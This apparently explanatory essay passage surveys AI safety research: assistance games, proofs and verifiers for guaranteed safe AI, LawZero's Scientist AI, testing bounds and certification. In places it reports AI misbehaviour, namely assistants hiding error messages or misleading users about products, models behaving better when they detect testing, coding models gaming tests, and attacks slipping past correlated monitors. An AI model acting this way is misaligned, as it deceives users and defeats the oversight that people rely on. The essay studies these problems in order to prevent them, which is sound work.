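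This is good evidence that engineers can make assistance games work on a problem far too large to solve exactly, but weaker evidence that they are better than the methods companies use. The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not run a full comparison with RLHF. That would have needed people to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The experiment also did not test safety at high capability. The game has no off switch, and the worst the assistant could do was put blocks in the wrong place. The assistant's training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so it never faced a person whose goals its designers had not imagined.

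### How much efficient learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simpler setting, in which a person and an assistant play many separate rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that only she can see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both see their shared reward. With the right learning algorithms, their average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

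The hard part is deciding what each signal should mean when the number of signals is limited. Suppose a person with one of ten possible cravings can show a robot cook a red or a green card, and the cook answers each colour with a fixed menu. Menu A satisfies cravings 1 to 5, menu B satisfies 6 to 10, and menu C satisfies 3 to 8. The best code assigns A and B to the two cards and covers all ten cravings. A cook that first picks the menu satisfying the most cravings chooses C, and adding A or B then brings the total to only eight. Checking every pair is easy with three menus, but with 100 menus and 20 cards there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations.

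The cook's simple method shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose some set of $k$ menus would satisfy every craving. Then at each step at least one menu satisfies $1/k$ or more of the cravings that are still unmet. If the cook always adds the most useful menu, the share left unmet after $k$ steps is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

This is 25% for two cards and approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as the number of cards grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get the same fraction using a more elaborate method, which they need because the pair has to learn while playing.

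They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, without ever wrongly answering "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The limit concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that a real assistant will fall 37% short of its potential. Houses, for example, have regularities that made the Minecraft game easier than its number of goals suggests.

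The guarantee also takes time to become useful. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds in the general version, or about four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance.

The guarantee holds even if her preferences change from round toround, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can depend on what the players do, the pair may never do as well as the best fixed strategies. For instance, with three possible preferences and two signals, an adversary who chooses the preferences can keep the pair at least a sixth of a point per round below that standard, when a perfect round earns one point. Real life is seldom that hostile, but the guarantee still does not cover Bob, because his taste for conspiracy theories came from the system's own recommendations.

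The person also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the assistant has to see the true reward after every round. A real assistant would see only her ratings or reactions, and would again have to infer her preferences from them.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

Even a machine that shares a person's goals may have reasons to keep information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything.

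In one encouraging example, an assistant is about to install software that a user needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. If the user can't tell whether it worked, running the experiment would average −0.5 points, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant first switches on error logging, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best plan is therefore for the assistant to reveal its own failures. RLHF can instead teach an assistant to hide error messages, because hiding them may earn it better ratings.

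The incentive can change when the assistant knows something it cannot tell the user. In another example, the user asks for a list of available versions of a program, only some of which work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work. If it cannot send her a message, its best plan is to remove the others from the list. As a single action, this takes information away from her. But if she knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some best plan always avoids interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy and the user knows that policy. They also prove that the assistant no longer needs to remove entries if it can freely tell her everything it knows. They do not expect this to be possible in practice, because messages take time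 to read and people misunderstand them.

Their second reason is more disturbing, because the assistant misleads the user in order to serve her better later. For example, a user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her, so it needs to learn whether she generally prefers those or machines with graphics processors. If she picks whichever computer she likes better, her choice won't reveal this. The assistant can therefore make one of them look like a graphics machine and see what she does. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly and the assistant can also communicate freely with her.

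The remaining reason is that people make mistakes, and better communication does not remove it. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 point or 7 with equal probability. A long manual would tell the user exactly how much better it is, and a short summary would tell her only which one is better. With noisy rationality and $\beta = 1$, she would earn on average

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} \approx 3.86$$

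with the manual, and $4/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 3.93$ with the summary, since the better setting is then worth 4 on average. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. Many people would prefer the summary too, so this example is harmless.

The result comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. In this model, the manual hurts her because learning that the difference between the settings is small makes her careless about choosing the better one. If real users don't behave like that, the assistant has hidden information without helping them. A wrong model of human error can lead a machine to misread what someone wants and to decide that she is better off knowing less.

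Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game in which each product's value has one part that only the user can see and another that the assistant may know. The assistant can block the user's view of bad products, but then she loses her own information about them. The assistant had a stronger incentive to block her view when it had more information that she lacked. This is worrying because very capable machines will often know far more than the people they help.

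### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers could train language models in the same way. The user's messages and the assistant's replies would be the moves in the game, and the hidden goal would be a task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play the user. A third would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

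This would correct a weakness of RLHF, which usually rewards one reply at a time. An assistant rewarded at the end of a conversation would have a reason to ask what the user meant, especially if the task took several messages to explain. It would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the actual task. If the user could see only some of the tests, a programming assistant would also have a reason to look for bugs she hadn't noticed.

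The judge's score would be a new proxy, though, so Byrnes's warning about models that fool a learned judge also applies here. This problem didn't arise in Minecraft because a program could compare every block with the blueprint. The simulated user could also introduce errors. If it states its needs more clearly than real people do, or never asks for something it will regret, the assistant will learn to help people unlike its real users. Laidlaw and colleagues could check their simulated builders against recordings of people working on assigned houses. Developers would have plenty of recordings of conversations about whether to change jobs, but no equivalent of the blueprint to compare them with.

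## What can be proved, and whether release should wait for proof

With a blueprint, a program can check every block of a Minecraft house and prove that the house is correct. Russell wants machines that are "provably beneficial" to people, whose wishes come with no blueprint. Whether that is a realistic aim depends on what "provably" means, and researchers offer three quite different things as proof:

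| What they offer | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an idealised machine | People benefit on average from a machine that meets the theorem's assumptions | Whether any real machine meets them |
| A formal check of a real system | The system keeps to a written safety specification in a mathematical model of its surroundings | Whether the model is accurate and the specification complete |
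| A statistical bound from testing | The failure rate is probably below some figure | Whether real use will resemble the tests |

### Theorems about idealised machines

The off-switch theorem and the result that an assistance game leaves people no worse off on average are both theorems about idealised machines. The algebra is sound, but a company could not use it to certify a product without first showing that its trained network behaves like the machine in the theorem. A high score in training does not establish this, since the CoinRun agent also scored well. The theorems are more useful to designers, who can work out from them which assumptions a machine has to satisfy.

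A theorem can also show that no system can meet all the requirements people set. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three of these strict definitions.

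The trick sentence "This system will never assert this sentence" shows how such a conflict can arise. If the system asserted it, the sentence would be false, so a safe system never does. The sentence is therefore true, and a person who trusts the system can work this out and say so, but the system cannot. This rules out a perfect system, but people could accept an assistant that stays silent about trick sentences. A practical guarantee would cover particular harms and allow a small chance of failure.

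### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, proposes guarantees of this kind for real systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

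Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir and tries to generate as much electricity as possible, which it does best when the water is high. In the world model, each day's inflow raises the level by anything from 0 to 3 metres, and the gate can lower it by up to 4. The specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. If the level is $h$ and the system proposes to release $u$, the verifier approves only if

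$$h + 3 - u \le 10$$

When the water is at 8 metres, the verifier rejects a release of half a metre, because the level could reach 10.5 metres, but approves a release of 1 metre. The gate can release more than the largest inflow, so there will always be an acceptable release the next day. Checking one day ahead is therefore enough to keep the level within the limit, as long as the world model remains accurate.

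The verifier checks each release that the neural network proposes, whatever led the network to propose it. So nobody has to understand the network, and it doesn't matter whether training gave it the objective its designers chose. That is a large advantage over methods that depend on training to produce good motives.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every context). The intuitions of a pool of human judges count as level 1, and a text in ordinary language that an AI system interprets counts as level 2. RLHF and AI companies' published constitutions are roughly at these levels. On the scale for verifiers, which goes up to 10, a standard set of tests is level 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier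 can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

Russell's proposal can fit into this scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that requires the machine to be provably beneficial to the human in an assistance game. The world model would then have to describe how her behaviour reflects her preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can learn this from behaviour alone.

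### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which dangers to worry about.

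*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model has to be true but does not have to be exact. The reservoir model gives only a range for the inflow and does not forecast the rain. Engineers can widen the range to be safer, but this makes the model less useful. If they allow for 5 metres of inflow, which is more than the gate can release, no controller can guarantee for long that the water will stay within the limit.

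The width of the range also determines how much the guarantee is worth. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that the verifier has approved stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose the inflow exceeds 3 metres on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. The guarantee for a year is then 99.6%. To guarantee a failure rate below one in ten million a year, the engineers would have to know that such a day comes less than once in ten million years, and no rainfall record is that long. The formula is pessimistic, because an unusually wet day does no harm if the reservoir happens to be low. But a proof about the physical world needs evidence for its model, and much of that evidence has to come from observation.

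Engineers can add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ. This is common practice, and it would work better for a gradual change in the climate than for a sudden flood. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can become capable enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is weaker because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where no auditor could read it.

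Both sides agree about some cases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

### Whether the specification can be complete

A specification can omit something important, just as an objective can. Suppose a village lies downstream of the reservoir, and the specification requires only that the water stay below 10 metres. If the controller releases 4 metres of water at once to stay below that limit, it meets the specification but floods the village.

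Leaving something out of a specification should be less harmful in one respect than leaving it out of an objective, because a system can satisfy a limit of 10 metres completely and then gains nothing by pushing the level lower. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with no upper limit for this reason. However, the controller still maximises electricity within the limits, so anything left out of both the objective and the specification can suffer, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is a strong optimiser.

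Another reply is to specify more than safety strictly requires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a machine that makes DNA. Showing that none of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell would guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, without anyone having to simulate a whole human body. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but people might accept that loss. It would still permit a virus that kills wheat unless someone thought to extend it to crops.

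A clever system might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. The same reply proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one possible. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it would have almost no room to hide anything. This could work for a question with a single answer, but there are many acceptable ways to run a reservoir or write a program. For such tasks, the verifier could at least limit the system's choice of solution.

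### What became of the British programme

A £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. David Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 the programme stopped a planned strand of machine learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it moved £18 million from this strand to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper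 has become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing projects will run to their planned end. The agency is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

Software is a sensible place to start, because a mathematical model can describe a program far more exactly than it can describe a river. In an earlier American programme, verified components in real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Software that AI agents cannot break into would have been valuable at Hugging Face in July 2026. Proof checking could also improve training. A coding model can earn a reward for code that passes a set of tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. Dalrymple expects a reward based on proofs to be much harder to hack, because a proof has to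 cover every case.

These aims are worthwhile but differ from the original one. Verified software protects other systems from a dangerous AI but doesn't make that AI safe. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and the idea of letting powerful AI act only through a verified gatekeeper will probably remain largely untested.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wants to keep goals out of the most capable part of an AI system. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's proposal for doing this. Its "Scientist AI" estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines what the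 system does with the estimates.

The design changes how the system learns from text. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the training data records that she wrote it, and the system has to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. Likewise, a fictional character's plea not to be switched off is evidence about what people write. The hope is that the system will learn to explain human drives without imitating them.

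The other main change is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues show why rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough, with an example that can be applied to a share price. Suppose the price moves up or down by 1 each day, and traders follow the predictor so closely that the chance of a rise equals whatever it forecasts, anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is then correct. The predictor could therefore steer the price towards 10, with no loss of accuracy, by forecasting 75% whenever the price was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

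Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call consequence invariance. Roughly, if two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them must make no difference. If the price starts at 0 and the situation is symmetrical, a predictor that satisfies the condition must treat rises and falls as mirror images. If it pushes the price up at −5, it must push the price down equally at 5, so it cannot steer the price towards 10 from both sides. It could still pull the price towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to meet the condition, but do not expect every predictor it produces to do so.

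Training involves chance, so it might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

When the possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. $C$ is the most that training could multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the upper limit is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

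The theorem does not show that either factor is small, so Bengio and colleagues argue for this separately. Their case for a small $R$ depends on a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor expects to raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, the predictor would usually have to underestimate many related risks consistently. To illustrate with my own numbers, if a plan needed 20 such mistakes, and each independently had an even chance of occurring, only about one predictor in a million would make them all. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a predictor that had failed to learn that a certain gas is poisonous could make all 20 at once.

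They expect $C$ to be small because consequence-invariant training has no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a predictor dangerous also happens to help it in training. The guarantee needs several further assumptions:

- The data and the starting probabilities must be neutral, so that nobody has chosen them to steer the predictions.
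- Somebody has to build the process that separates claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues state what it must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm.
- Even an ideal reasoner can recognise only the dangers that the data reveals, so the data has to contain enough information about them.
- People must specify the harms that the guardrail looks for, which brings back the problem of incomplete specifications.

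The guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

The exclusion of agents matters commercially because most customers want agents. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can drive a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be that reliable in practice. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because progress at the leading companies has become so fast and expensive.

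### How much testing can establish

Testing requires neither a world model nor a theory of how the system works. But it takes an enormous amount of testing to establish that a failure is very rare. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times a year. The chance of seeing no failure in $T$ system-years (one system running for a year is one system-year) is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

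$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a failure rate of one in ten million a year, $T$ is about 30 million system-years without a failure. Testers would have to run a million copies for 30 years. If one copy failed, they would need about 47 million system-years in total to support the same claim.

In a smaller example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene "probably" has a failure rate of less than one per million miles. By the same formula, "probably" here means only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three million miles. They add that this holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, might become more aggressive around such cars once they got used to them.

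Running many copies of an AI model at once saves time, but the copies share the same faults. If a fault appears only after some event that has not happened yet, 30 million copies can run for a year without revealing it. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in use.

Combining safeguards can make the task much easier. Suppose each of two monitors misses one attack in 10,000, a rate that testers could support with about 30,000 simulated attacks on each. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, both miss only one attack in 100 million. But two monitors trained on similar data may miss similar attacks. If the second misses 1% of the attacks that get past the first, one attack in a million gets past both, 100 times as many as if their mistakes were independent. To rule this out, testers would have to know a lot about the attacks that the first monitor misses,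 which are rare by design.

### Certification before release

In 2026 Russell called for AI systems to require certification before release, as aircraft do. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar comparison with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and think that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. People kept building bridges while engineers worked out the theory. Releasing AI systems before there is a theory of their safety could be more dangerous, because people who lose control of a machine may not get another chance, as a town does when it replaces a collapsed bridge.

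An aircraft's certificate depends on well-understood physics, a great deal of testing and limits on how people may fly the aircraft. It doesn't prove that the aircraft will never crash, so requiring certification is a weaker demand than requiring proof, and the objections affect the two demands differently.

The main objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody can yet provide it for a general-purpose chatbot, so the requirement would in effect ban chatbots. A ban seems excessive for a model that can do only limited harm. It is easier to defend for a system that could plausibly escape human control, because if its developer cannot show that it is safe, that is itself a reason not to release it.

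Cost is a problem for both. Formal verification takes highly specialised labour even for fairly simple software. Supporters reply that developers can reuse world models and specifications, and that AI is getting better at writing proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that success rates on one set of formal mathematics problems rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Certification could also bring in money by easing doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, which Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe as a barrier to adoption.

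Competition is harder to deal with. Casper and Mindermann estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If certification took two years, people could be using an equally capable uncertified model before the certified one came out. A national rule would therefore need support from other countries. Formal proofs might help, because rivals could check them without trusting each other, and in some cases without seeing each other's secrets. But proofs would only make an agreement easier to verify, and governments would still have to be willing to make one.

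Regulators could require certificates without waiting for better proofs. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. A certificate that required existing methods would fall far short of a standard of one failure in ten million years, but would still be an improvement. For the most dangerous systems, regulators could demand stronger evidence and refuse release if developers could not provide it.

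### How far the field has changed course

Certification applies to finished products, but Russell also wants researchers to rebuild the methods used to make them, including search, planning and reinforcement learning, so that these methods no longer need a fixed objective. A route planner rebuilt this way might be uncertain whether the owner of a lawn minds footprints, and its best plan could begin by asking her, as the vacuum robot's plan began by asking about the leaves.

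"Rebuild" may overstate how much has to change. Existing methods for planning with hidden information can solve this problem if engineers treat the owner's preference as one more hidden fact. The harder part is getting good evidence about preferences in situations more complicated than a lawn. Researchers have adapted some of the field's standard tools, and AssistanceZero is the most impressive example so far.

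Companies have adopted much less of this. They write specifications, run tests and occasionally shelve a release. These practices address some of Russell's concerns, but they correct the standard model without replacing it.

The Singapore Consensus shows a similar pattern among researchers. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Russell sat on its steering committee. It has sections on specifying a system's purpose and on verifying that the system works as specified. A companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles. However, the research priorities in the executive summary are misuse, the safety of downloadable models, and ways to test and control AI that resists oversight, and they do not include replacing fixed objectives.

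Researchers have therefore taken up Russell's concern about losing control more readily than his proposed solution. Casper and Mindermann report that AI behaviour that undermines control is now a major practical problem in safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and people may struggle to check whether that oversight works.
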